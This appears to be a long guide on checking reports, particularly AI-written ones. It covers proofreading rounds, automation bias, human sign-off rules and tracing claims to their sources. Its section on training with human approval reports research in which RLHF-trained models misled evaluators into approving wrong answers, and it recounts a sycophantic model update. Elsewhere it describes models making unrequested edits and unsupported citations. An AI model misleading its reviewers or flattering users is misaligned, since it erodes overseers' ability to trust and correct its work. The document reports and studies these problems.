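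The share of errors found also fell in the third round. By the volunteers' figures, the first round removed 75% of the 274 real errors known at that stage, the second removed 75–80% of the rest, and the third removed 44–57% of what remained. The last two figures are ranges because the published counts of errors removed and errors remaining differ by four. All these rates are somewhat too high, because the 274 excludes any error that nobody found in the first three rounds. Including those errors would lower the third round's rate most, because they make up a larger share of the errors left by then.

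The same book had also gone through the normal sequence of rounds, in which qualified volunteers do the second and third. They found 55 and 9 errors, almost the same as the 55 and 8 found by repeating the first round. So on this book the qualified volunteers did no better than volunteers who had not had to qualify. One wiki contributor objected that leaving out end-of-line hyphens hides a real difference between the two groups, and may be right.

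Unlike the scanning errors, the misprints in the printed book showed no sign of declining from round 4 to round 10, when readers reported 3, 3, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 5 of them. A few of these may be the same misprint reported twice. Misprints probably kept turning up because the scan contains them too, so a volunteer who compares the text with the scan sees no difference and has to notice that the book itself is wrong. In a report, the equivalent is a figure copied correctly from a source that is mistaken. A checker will never find that error by comparing the report with the source, however many times they do it.

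### Harder errors, boredom and familiarity

Volunteers at Distributed Proofreaders found that people catch a smaller share of the errors in a text when it has fewer of them. They considered two explanations, which can both be true. The remaining errors may be harder to find, and people who come across few errors may become bored and stop looking properly. If boredom is the main problem, planting some errors in a nearly clean report would help keep reviewers alert. If the remaining errors are hard to see, planting easy ones would do little, and the reviewer needs another method.

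There is decent evidence that people look less carefully when there is little to find. *The Influence of Error Density on Error Detection Efficiency* (Ahr, 1959) reviews several early experiments. In one, people who watched a simulated radar screen for three hours detected 46% of the targets when 10 appeared each hour and 88% when 40 did. Another is closer to checking a report, because people had to verify dial settings. They caught about 81% of the wrong settings when fewer than 2% were wrong, and over 95% when at least 13% were.

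Ahr also describes an experiment by the psychologist Holland that suggests how this happens. People sat in the dark and had to report whenever a pointer moved on a dial. They could see the dial only by pressing a key, which lit it for 0.07 seconds, so Holland could count how often they looked. When the pointer moved at regular intervals, people stopped looking after each movement and began again as the next one became due. Someone reading a report that four colleagues have already corrected has little reason to expect an error on the next page, and may likewise look for errors less often.

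However, some of this effect may come from answering too fast. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* found that people missed far fewer rare targets in visual searches when they could correct a hasty answer. Reviewers can nearly always turn back a page, so the rarity of errors may affect them less than it affects people doing visual searches who can't go back.

Errors differ in difficulty even on the first reading, before anyone has had time to become bored with a clean text. Panko's students, for example, tended to miss the same spreadsheet errors. This difference is enough to produce the falling catch rate in the 60/40 table, because readers catch more of the easy errors first and the ones left are harder to find. Boredom can lower the catch rate further but isn't needed to explain the fall.

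The repeated readings of *The Planet Strappers* are also weak evidence against boredom as the explanation. Readers in rounds 8 to 10 still reported five to seven misprints a round, which suggests that they were paying attention. They may have been unusually keen, though, because the website labelled the book as part of the experiment.

Researchers could test directly whether reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare. They would put the same 20 errors into two copies of a report, one otherwise clean and the other with 100 further errors. If reviewers found fewer of the 20 in the clean copy, the difference could not be due to the difficulty of the errors. Until somebody does this with realistic reports, a report's owner should assume that the remaining errors are hard to find and that boredom makes reviewers somewhat more likely to miss them.

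When the same person rereads a report, they are also more familiar with the text. *Proofreading familiar text*, a series of experiments, found that people detected spelling errors faster and more accurately in passages they already knew, although writers often complain that they can't see the mistakes in their own work because they know what it is supposed to say. The advantage came from more efficient processing, and the experiments found no sign that readers had stopped attending to the words or their meaning.

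Those were spelling errors, and familiarity probably helps less with errors of fact. A reviewer who wrongly believes that a law took effect in 2021 will approve that date on every reading, so their detection probability for that error is zero. It might be 0.7 for a colleague who knows the law. An error that is hard for one person to find may be easier for another, which is a good reason to give the second pass to somebody else. In tests at Distributed Proofreaders, a second set of first-round volunteers found 40 of the 55 errors that the qualified volunteers found in the same text, plus 15 that the qualified volunteers missed.

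### Corrections that introduce new errors

Corrections can introduce new errors, which the arithmetic so far does not include. Someone who corrects a total in a table may forget to change the same figure in the summary, so that the report contradicts itself. Acting on a false alarm can also introduce an error.

The effect on the yield depends on when these new errors arise. If one in ten corrections creates a new error, later passes make fewer corrections and so add fewer errors. The number of errors still shrinks towards zero, but more slowly. Suppose instead that every pass adds three new errors, however many it finds, because reviewers always rewrite a few sentences that were fine. If each pass finds 30% of the errors present, the number settles at 10, because each reviewer then finds three and adds three. In general, with c new errors per pass and a detection probability of p, the number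 of errors settles at c/p and the yield settles at c.

Changes in Distributed Proofreaders' repeated rounds levelled off in roughly this way. The volunteers plotted the number of changes in each round against the number in the round before, for 80 rounds in all, and found the point where it would stop falling. They called this point the noise floor, and it was about one changed word in 2,330, or one every 11 typical pages. Their second method was to add up all the changes and subtract the net difference between the first and last versions, which left the changes that somebody later undid or redid. These averaged about 0.06% of the words per round.

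Much of this noise was disagreement about style. In round 6 of *The Planet Strappers*, one volunteer changed a very large number of ellipses, against the project's instructions. In the wider experiment, single volunteers added many hyphens in rounds 5 and 7, and proofreaders in the following round removed them all. The volunteer who did most of the analysis, username piggy, sorted the changes by type in *CiP ocrdiff2 in P1*. Some types disappeared within a few rounds, while others fell and then levelled off. Only one of the seven real errors in round 8 was clearly a proofreader's own mistake. These figures therefore show that readers never stop making changes, but they are much weaker evidence of how often those changes make a text worse.

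This ruled out "Proof until there are no more changes" as a rule for the volunteers, at least in rounds open to beginners. It is a poor rule for reports too, because a reviewer can usually find a sentence to improve. An owner who counts every edit as an error found will conclude that the report is still full of errors when the reviewers are only disagreeing about punctuation. The owner should count only changes that correct an error towards the yield, and should record separately any error that an earlier correction caused.

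The risk may be larger when an AI system makes the corrections. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 language models on documents from 52 fields of work. Each model had to make a complicated edit, such as splitting a set of accounts into separate files by type of expense, and then reverse it. A perfect model would return the original document. After one edit and reversal, the three best models scored 94–97% for similarity to the original. After ten such pairs, they scored 72–81%, and the average for all 19 models was about 50%.

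The errors were severe but few, so they are hard to notice in a document that otherwise looks the same. Python code was the only field in which most of the models returned the document mostly intact. The results were slightly worse when four of the models could edit the files with simple tools instead of writing the whole document out again.

Changing a wrong date is much simpler than reorganising a set of accounts, and an owner would rarely ask for 20 such edits in a row. The percentages therefore don't predict the damage from an ordinary list of corrections, and newer models may do better. But an AI system correcting any report can fail in the same way, by making unrequested changes to passages that reviewers have already approved. The owner can guard against this by comparing the old and new versions with an ordinary file comparison tool and checking every difference that was not on the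 list of corrections. This takes a few minutes for a typical report and catches damage that a reviewer reading only the new version would probably miss.

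## How people check text that an AI has written

Journal reviewers, Panko's students and Cole's readers all checked work by people. An AI draft can contain the same kinds of error, but it lacks some of the clues that help people find them in human writing.

A careless human author usually leaves signs, such as clumsy sentences or half-finished footnotes, and a reviewer learns to slow down there. AI systems write clean sentences and tidy footnotes even when the content is wrong. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from the conversation, on 142 recorded or scripted medical consultations. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in their notes on telephone consultations. In another consultation the patient's name was inaudible, and one scribe called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy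 drug. A reader might notice that error but would not notice an invented name as ordinary as "John Smith".

A reviewer can ask a human author where a figure came from. An AI system will answer the same question, but it generates the answer afresh, so even a plausible explanation may not describe how the figure got into the draft. The colleague who ran the tool may know no more than the reviewer. Keeping the prompts and source files helps, because the reviewer can at least see what material the tool had.

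AI also speeds up drafting without speeding up checking. Suppose an analyst goes from writing one report a week to four, and each takes five hours to check. The reviewer then needs 20 hours a week instead of five, and if nobody provides the extra hours, each report gets less attention. *Impact of an AI medical scribe after 375 000 notes*, a vendor's study of its own product, estimates that the time clinicians spent on each note fell from 6.69 minutes to 4.72. They spent a median of 93 seconds editing, and editing time didn't fall significantly as they got used to the tool.

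A better AI tool makes fewer errors, but people tend to miss rare things more often. Reviewers also get fewer chances to learn that the tool makes mistakes. If 2% of a report's claims are wrong, a reviewer who checks 30 of them at random has about a 55% chance of finding no errors (0.98³⁰), even though a 300-claim report would contain six. Fox and colleagues mention a workshop held by Britain's medicines regulator, where delegates worried that clinicians check less as a product proves reliable.

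### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka wrote about it in 1996. It leads people either to follow a machine when it is wrong (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the machine didn't point it out (an error of omission).

A reviewer checking an AI-written report can make two kinds of error. The first is accepting a wrong figure, such as Accenture's ranking for Ghana. The second is missing something the draft leaves out. If a merger study omits redundancy pay, for example, a reviewer working down its list of costs may never think of it, because they consider only the costs on the list.

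In the audits of AI-drafted medical notes that Fox and colleagues collected, omissions made up 54–86% of the errors. The checkers could find omissions because they had just read the consultation aloud or had a list of what the note should contain.

Doctors checking notes of their own consultations have a similar advantage, because they were in the room. In a pilot reported in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and checked 356 of them for four types of error. Accidental omissions were the most common, in 18% of the notes checked. Somebody reviewing a consultant's report usually wasn't at the interviews and hasn't read the source documents, so it is worth having them list what the report should cover before they open the draft.

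### When people follow a wrong answer

The best-known recent experiments on errors of commission come from Shaw and Nave (2026) at the Wharton School. Their paper, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people seven short puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. In the classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people want to say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

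Most participants could consult a chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. In the first study, 238 of the 359 participants had the chatbot and the other 121 worked alone. People with the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time.

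Smith (2026), in *Wharton Study*, a news article labelled as AI-generated, applies that 79.8% to all 1,372 participants. The figure comes from the 238 people who had a chatbot in the first study, and covers only the puzzles where they consulted it. Across all the studies, the figure was 73.2%. The article also gets the title of Shaw and Nave's paper wrong, and it states as fact that users believe they worked out the answer themselves, which Shaw and Nave say only may happen. A reviewer who confirmed that both "1,372" and "79.8%" appear in the paper would miss the main error.

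Even the correct figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. People working alone got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong, and people with a faulty chatbot available got 68.5% wrong, about 14 percentage points more. Nearly all of that difference must come from the 53% of puzzles where people consulted the chatbot, so a wrong answer probably lowered their accuracy on those puzzles by about 27 points (14.3/0.53). This is still a large effect, but it doesn't mean that the chatbot misled people four times out of five.

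The third study tested whether people do better when accuracy matters to them. One group earned, for each correct answer, 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery, and found out immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. The table compares this group with the control group and with the first study.

| Group | Correct without AI | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Wrong AI answers followed, when consulted |
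|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 79.8% |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 80.0% |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 57.7% |

With pay and feedback, people rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers, compared with 20.0% without them. They also followed correct answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. But they still followed most of the wrong answers, and they got only 45.5% of puzzles right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% on the puzzle they did without it. That gap is at least as wide as the control group's, though the comparison is rough because each person did only one puzzle without the chatbot.

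Shaw and Nave gave people the money and the feedback together, so the experiment can't show which one mattered. It would be useful to know, because money is easy to offer, but people checking a report almost never get immediate feedback on whether a claim they approved was true.

In the second study, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They followed wrong answers about as often as people without a limit (72.3% against 74.6%), but they were worse at finding the right ones. In the combined results, people under time pressure rejected a wrong answer and found the right one 6.2% of the time, compared with 37.1% for the group with pay and feedback. A hurried reviewer may suspect that a figure is wrong but be unable to correct it.

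Having the chatbot also made people more confident. In the first study, they rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for people working alone, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. People who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that the suppression persists even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. "I couldn't verify this" is often the most useful thing a reviewer can write, so a checking form should offer it alongside "right" and "wrong".

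A reviewer may be more likely to find errors in a report than the participants were in these puzzles, because the reviewer knows that finding errors is the job, and nobody asked the participants to check the chatbot's work. But errors in a report may also be harder to find. Each puzzle contained everything needed to work out the answer in a few lines, while the evidence against a wrong claim in a report is often in a document that the reviewer hasn't opened.

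### Police supervisors

Some American police departments now use AI tools to draft officers' reports, which a supervisor has to approve. Adams and colleagues collected 354 ratings of 80 reports from 92 supervisors, who had spent an average of 21.8 years in jobs that involved approving reports. The reports came from a randomised trial in which only some had been drafted with AI, and the supervisors didn't know which.

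The supervisors could not tell AI-assisted reports from the others any better than chance. They rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate, and slightly worse on all six of the qualities measured, but approved both kinds equally often, about 22% of the time. The difference in ratings is uncertain. The accuracy result has a p-value of 0.038, which is weak evidence when a study tests six qualities at once. All six scores were lower, which would be unlikely by chance if they were independent, but a supervisor who dislikes a report will probably mark it down on several qualities.

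Supervisors turned down nearly four in five reports, so they were willing to use their authority to send reports back. But their decisions didn't distinguish between the two kinds of report. An organisation that judges its reviewers by how often they reject reports could easily miss this.

The supervisors also rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete, but approved them anyway. The tool works only from a transcript, so the draft can't include anything an officer saw but nobody mentioned aloud, unless the officer adds it. Adams and colleagues blame the quality criteria, which don't catch this gap, and conclude that supervisors need retraining. A simple first step would be to tell supervisors what a transcript can miss and have them ask the officer about it.

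The study shows what experienced people approve, but not what they notice. It doesn't measure what share of errors they catch, because nobody planted errors in the reports or counted the ones already there.

### Clinicians and an automated reviewer

A preprint from August 2026 seems to show that clinicians missed three quarters of the faulty AI notes in a study. It has not been peer reviewed, and all of its authors work for the company whose product they tested. Fox and colleagues report that the company compared AI notes with clinicians' notes for 385 consultations in five countries. Clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2% of the AI notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%.

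If every note the automated reviewer flagged was wrong, and the notes the clinicians flagged were among them, the clinicians caught about 25% of the wrong notes (6.2/24.4). But the automated reviewer may simply have been stricter. Fox and colleagues gave an AI model 1,295 possible errors and told it to reject any that it could reasonably defend, and it confirmed 9.3% of them. When they told the same model to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, it confirmed 79.0%. Changing the instructions alone can therefore produce a much larger gap than the one between the clinicians and the automated reviewer.

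Asking more clinicians doesn't settle which count is right. In another preprint that Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine, and their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Clinicians behave very differently when they are shown a possible error. Fox and colleagues showed two clinicians a total of 46 possible errors, and the clinicians accepted 45, including 13 that the study's own AI reviewers had rejected under the strict instruction. Nearly all of the 46 may have been genuine errors, but people may also tend to agree with a flag they are asked to check. Fox and colleagues admit that their test can't separate these explanations. If the second is right, automation bias affects the checking of AI-found errors as well as AI-written text. One safeguard is to mix in some flags known to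 be false and see whether the reviewer rejects them.

Fox and colleagues build commercial evaluation tools, so they have an interest in showing that ordinary sign-off isn't enough. But they say clearly that their study doesn't measure which errors a clinician would catch when signing a note.

None of these experiments used a long report. They used short puzzles, police reports and clinical notes, which one person can hold in mind, unlike a 60-page analysis. To fill this gap, researchers could plant invented sources, wrong figures and omissions in a long report, tell half of the reviewers that an AI wrote it and the other half that a colleague did, and compare how many errors each group finds. Labelling AI drafts would be an easy improvement if the first group found more errors, but harmful if that group found fewer because it trusted the AI.

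### Training a model on people's approval

An older worry is that the way companies train AI models may make their text harder to check. Many models learn partly from human feedback, in which people rate answers and training makes highly rated ones more likely. If the raters can't tell a correct answer from a wrong but convincing one, training makes both more likely.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested how training a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects people's ability to check its work. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether the model's answers to questions about a long passage, or the computer programs it wrote, were correct. After the training, people approved more of the model's work, but it was no more likely to be correct. The paper reports that approval of wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the passages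 and 18.3% for the programs. The models were small and are now long out of date, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably contributed to this behaviour. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because the other tests and the users' ratings looked good.

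Developers have since made more use of training that rewards AI models for results a computer can check, such as a program passing its tests. This should reduce the models' incentive to give convincing but wrong answers in mathematics and programming. It helps less with policy analysis, because no program can score the conclusion.

### Rules that rely on a person's sign-off

Laws on AI often deal with its errors by requiring a person to oversee it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used to select job applicants or decide who gets public benefits. Their makers must design them so that people can understand the output, override it and stop the system. The article names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Under Article 26, organisations using these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,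 training and authority.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 doesn't apply to most AI-written reports, such as market studies and policy reviews, because it covers only high-risk systems. Article 50 requires organisations to disclose that a text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The article sets no minimum standard for this review, so a quick read could arguably count.

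Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight of algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies ask, because they are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. He also argued that the policies legitimise flawed systems, since an agency can point to the person who makes the final decision to defend a tool it should never have bought. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame, although they chose neither the tool nor the conditions they work in.

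Fox and colleagues report that in Great Britain, an AI scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to review doesn't count as a medical device, and that this decision rests on the clinician's review. The rule is reasonable if clinicians catch most errors, but if they catch only a quarter, it exempts a product from device regulation because of a safeguard that mostly fails. Nobody has good evidence on which is closer to the truth.

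Green would keep people in the process but require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that the planned oversight works in practice. The public should then be able to examine that case and approve or reject it. His evidence predates today's chatbots and came largely from algorithms that produce scores and recommendations. A reviewer can test the individual claims in a written report, which is hard to do with a single risk score, but this helps only if the reviewer does it.

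### When human review works

By contrast, *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. If those figures are the shares of notes with at least one such error, checking fixed nearly nine in ten of the faulty notes, a far better result than any the journal reviewers achieved.

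Speech recognition may be unusually easy to check. Its errors tend to be wrong words, which often make the sentence nonsensical, and a reviewer can compare the text with a recording or with their own memory of the conversation. A modern AI scribe's errors are more likely to read well, and the same review warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot in AI-drafted notes. Still, the result shows that people can check a machine's writing well when the errors are visible and the correct information is easy to get.

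Reviewers also need enough time. In simulations described in *For the record*, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft, about three times the 93 seconds in the vendor's study. The notes and products differed, so the shorter time doesn't prove that anyone was careless. Still, managers have reason to compare how long people spend checking with how long proper checking takes.

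OpenAI's testers found that a reviewer's authority matters too. A reviewer who can only comment on a report will not stop a bad one from going out on deadline day. The police supervisors had both experience and the power to reject reports, but that wasn't enough because their criteria didn't cover the way this tool fails. The doctors in Taylor's pilot were checking for four named types of error, so they at least knew to look for omissions.

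Feedback is probably the condition that organisations neglect most. In Shaw and Nave's third study, people who were paid and told at once whether each answer was right rejected about twice as many of the chatbot's wrong answers as the control group did, although the pay may explain some of the difference. A reviewer usually hears about a missed error only if a client or a journalist finds it. An organisation can give feedback sooner by having a second person check a few approved claims against their sources in the same week and show the first reviewer any missed errors.

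Green and the defenders of human review disagree less than they first appear to. Both would expect a reviewer with 90 seconds, no sources and no idea how the tool fails to miss many errors. They disagree about how often organisations will give reviewers better conditions when a signature alone satisfies the rule. Green's demand for evidence in advance is the stronger position here, because testing reviewers takes little effort compared with the harm a bad report can do. Fox and colleagues suggest testing clinicians by giving them notes with confirmed errors and counting how many they catch at their normal reading speed.

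## Checking claims against their sources

Source tracing means opening the source behind a claim to check whether it exists and supports the claim. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, does this for every sentence in its reports. According to GAO's *the rigorous process for producing fact based information* (2019), the team writing a report links each sentence to its evidence. An analyst who did not work on the report then checks every link, judges whether the evidence is sufficient and credible, and approves or rejects each sentence.

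Most organisations can't spare that much time for an AI draft, so they have to choose which claims to trace. A reviewer who starts at the first footnote and stops when time runs out will check the introduction thoroughly but may never reach the costs.

### Choosing which claims to check

The reviewer should first write down the decision and the conclusion in the report that it depends on. A council deciding whether to replace its buses might write, "We will buy electric buses if they recover their extra cost within eight years. According to the report, they will take about two."

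Next, the reviewer lists the claims that would change the decision if they were false, including those that would change it only in combination. If the report says the buses recover their cost in two years and the limit is eight, one wrong figure may not change the decision but three might, so the reviewer lists every figure used to calculate the two years. Writing out the argument like this also exposes invalid inferences, because the reviewer has to state what each conclusion follows from.

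The reviewer traces the listed claims first, then a random sample of the rest. It is best to number the remaining claims and use a spreadsheet to pick the sample, because people who choose for themselves may favour claims that are easy to look up. The sample guards against mistakes in the ranking and gives some idea of how common errors are in the rest of the report, although finding no errors in a small sample is only weak evidence that the rest has few.

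In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to check AI-written research reports in their own fields. They similarly sampled claims by importance and risk, because a single difficult claim can take hours to check.

### Four tests for each claim

The reviewer checks that a source exists by looking for it in the journal's archive, in a library catalogue or on the publisher's website. A working link doesn't prove that the source exists, because it may lead to a different document.

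To check whether a source supports a claim, the reviewer finds the relevant passage and copies it next to the claim. The grading instructions in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI research reports, are a good model for judging support. A source that backs only part of a claim counts as partial support. The reviewer must not ignore the claim's dates, conditions or denominators, or fill in missing steps. For example, a survey of large employers doesn't support a claim about all employers. If the reviewer can't open a source, the verdict is "insufficient material", not "contradicted".

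The reviewer then checks whether the source is current and suits the decision. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on AI health misinformation, separates this question from whether the source supports the claim, and lists study design, date and population among the things to consider. For example, a study of hospital patients can be real, recent and accurately quoted but of little use for a decision about schools.

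Finally, the reviewer recalculates any figure that the report derives from other figures. According to one AI answer used in an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The same answer gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half.

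Huang and colleagues point out that checking citations misses claims that have none, and doesn't catch sources that are outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. When the decision depends on a claim, the reviewer should therefore look for a second source that didn't take its figure from the first.

The tests can't find omissions either. To find these, before opening the report, the reviewer works from the question to list what somebody would need to know to make the decision. The reviewer then compares the report with this list. The people who would carry out the decision can help write it.

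If an AI tool rewrites the report afterwards, the reviewer has to check the citations again. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) found that reports by OpenAI's deep research agent lost an average of 7 supported claims and 11 citations when the agent revised them. After another agent, Sonar, reflected on its drafts and revised them, 68% of its reports had no citations.

### A worked example

The ten claims below come from an invented AI-written report about the council's buses. They include one error of each of the six kinds.

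| No. | Claim in the report | What the reviewer finds | Step that finds the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The council runs 30 diesel buses, and each covers 60,000 km a year | Fleet records agree | No error |
| 2 | Electric buses cost £150,000 more each than diesel ones, or £4.5m in total | Supplier's quotation agrees | No error |
| 3 | A national grant pays 75% of the extra cost | The grant fell to 40% in April | Testing whether the source is current |
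| 4 | Each electric bus saves 25p per km in fuel and maintenance | A nearby operator's accounts agree | No error |
| 5 | The fleet would save £540,000 a year | 30 × 60,000 × £0.25 = £450,000 | Recalculating the figure |
| 6 | Batteries last 15 years, according to a 2024 journal paper | The journal never published this paper | Testing whether the source exists |
| 7 | Breakdowns halved in two towns that replaced 15-year-old diesel buses with electric ones, so electric buses are more reliable | New diesel buses might have halved them too | Writing out the argument |
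| 8 | Passengers in a trial preferred electric buses | The trial is real, but nobody asked the passengers | Testing whether the source says this |
| 9 | The diesel buses emit about 2,000 tonnes of CO₂ a year | Council's emissions records agree | No error |
| 10 | The diesel buses are due for replacement in 2028 | Fleet records agree | No error |
| – | Nothing about chargers | Chargers would cost £1.5m | Starting from the question |

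Claims 1–5 determine how long the buses take to recover their extra cost. Claim 6 matters too, because the council would have to pay to replace the batteries if they failed within eight years. The reviewer therefore traces all six. If they then sample two of the other four claims, they have an even chance of including claim 8.

In the report, the council pays £1.125m after the grant and recovers it in about two years by saving £540,000 a year. With the correct grant and savings, the council pays £2.7m and recovers it in six years, which is still within its limit. But the report also omits £1.5m for chargers. Including them raises the council's cost to £4.2m and the payback period to just over nine years, which exceeds the limit and reverses the decision. The reviewer could have traced every footnote without finding this omission.

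### Why tracing finds errors that rereading misses

A reader could find the errors in claims 5 and 7 from the report alone, but would need outside information to find the other four. Somebody who doesn't know that the grant has fallen will miss the error in claim 3 however many times they read the report, but will probably see it as soon as they open the grant's web page.

In the earlier example of 60 easy and 40 hard errors, two readings leave about 38. If source tracing then finds 60% of those, about 15 remain. Five more readings instead of tracing would leave about 19. The 60% is an assumption, but tracing leaves fewer errors than the extra readings if it finds more than about half of the 38.

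There is some evidence that 60% is plausible. Huang and colleagues gave their specialists 143 hidden test claims, 120 with a planted error and 23 that were sound. The specialists judged 60.8% correctly, which means they caught between 53% and 73% of the planted errors, depending on how they did on the sound claims. They were working in their own fields and knew they had to pass hidden tests to receive full pay, so an ordinary reviewer might do worse. They also judged claims that somebody else had picked out, and didn't have to look for omissions.

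Tracing a report's citations to their sources can take much longer than reading the report. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) describes AI-written reports of 1,500–4,000 words that typically contain 74–78 citations. At eight minutes each, tracing 75 citations takes 10 hours. Five more careful readings would take the same time if each took two hours, roughly what the BMJ's reviewers spent on a paper.

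A reviewer with 10 hours to check 75 citations has eight minutes for each. That is plenty to confirm that a paper exists, but it may not be enough to find one figure in a long official document. Huang and colleagues spent more than 400 hours of expert time on 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim, including later rounds in which experts reconsidered disputed verdicts. At that pace, 75 citations would take over 30 hours, and the reviewer would get through only about 24 in the time available. They would do better to check the 24 claims that matter most than the first 24 in the report.

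### How often citations support their claims

Several teams have recently measured how often the citations in AI research reports support the claims attached to them. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. An AI judge compared each claim with the page cited for it. The table gives the results for six of the 11 commercial models.

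| Model | Link works | Page is on the right topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Only one of GPT-5.4's links failed in 2,159 checks, but fewer than half of its citations supported the claims they were attached to. A reviewer who clicked on each link and glanced at the page would have approved nearly all of the citations.

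The last column may overstate the problem. A citation fails if the judge is uncertain, and the scoring applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, even if it was meant only for the last one. People reviewed only 50–100 of the judge's verdicts. Developers have since released newer models.

Onweller and colleagues also raised the limit on how many times two of the models could use search and other tools, from 2 to 150. The share of citations that supported the claim fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, so a long list of sources is not a sign that a report is reliable. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up facts when they have too many sources to combine. More searching may also lead a model to make more ambitious claims, which would be harder to support.

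Citation accuracy scores vary considerably between studies. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 303 questions to public AI search and research tools. In August 2025, 79.1% of the citations from GPT-5's deep research mode were accurate. For Gemini's, the paper's table gives 50.3% but its text gives 40.3%. An AI judge produced these figures, and its verdicts agreed only moderately with people's (a correlation of 0.62). *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes scores from another 2025 benchmark, 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search.

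The questions, models and scoring rules all differed, so nobody can use these rates to predict how many citations in a particular report are sound. An organisation that relies on one AI tool could get a more useful figure by tracing every citation in a few of that tool's reports.

A claim may be true even if the cited source doesn't support it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied systems in which several AI agents search for and summarise material, and a lead agent assembles the report. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the lead agent introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. In about 31% of those cases, the material it had received did not support the statement. The rest were citation mistakes, such as missing or incomplete citations. When a source doesn't support a claim, a reviewer should therefore look for one that does before deleting the claim.

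Hirsch and colleagues also found that agents summarising one document at a time made mistakes in 1–15% of the sentences sampled, while an AI-Q agent that summarised several documents together made mistakes in 62%. Their automated method agreed with people on only 76% of the 50 test sentences, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large. Sentences that combine several sources are a good place to look for errors.

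Huang and colleagues' specialists compared claims with the wider research literature as well as the cited pages. Excluding planted errors, 27% of the claims in the test set were unsupported. This rate may be higher than the rate for whole reports because the claims were chosen for their importance and risk, but these are also the claims a reviewer would trace first.

### Whether sources and explanations help people judge an answer

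AI tools often show an explanation, a link or a confidence mark next to an answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps people make better decisions only if it makes the answer easier to verify. In its clearest example, an AI draws a route through a maze. Finding a route may take a long time, but anyone can follow the drawn one and see whether it crosses a wall. By contrast, an AI that classifies a film review as positive might highlight the words that influenced it most. The highlights show how it reached the answer but not whether the answer is right.

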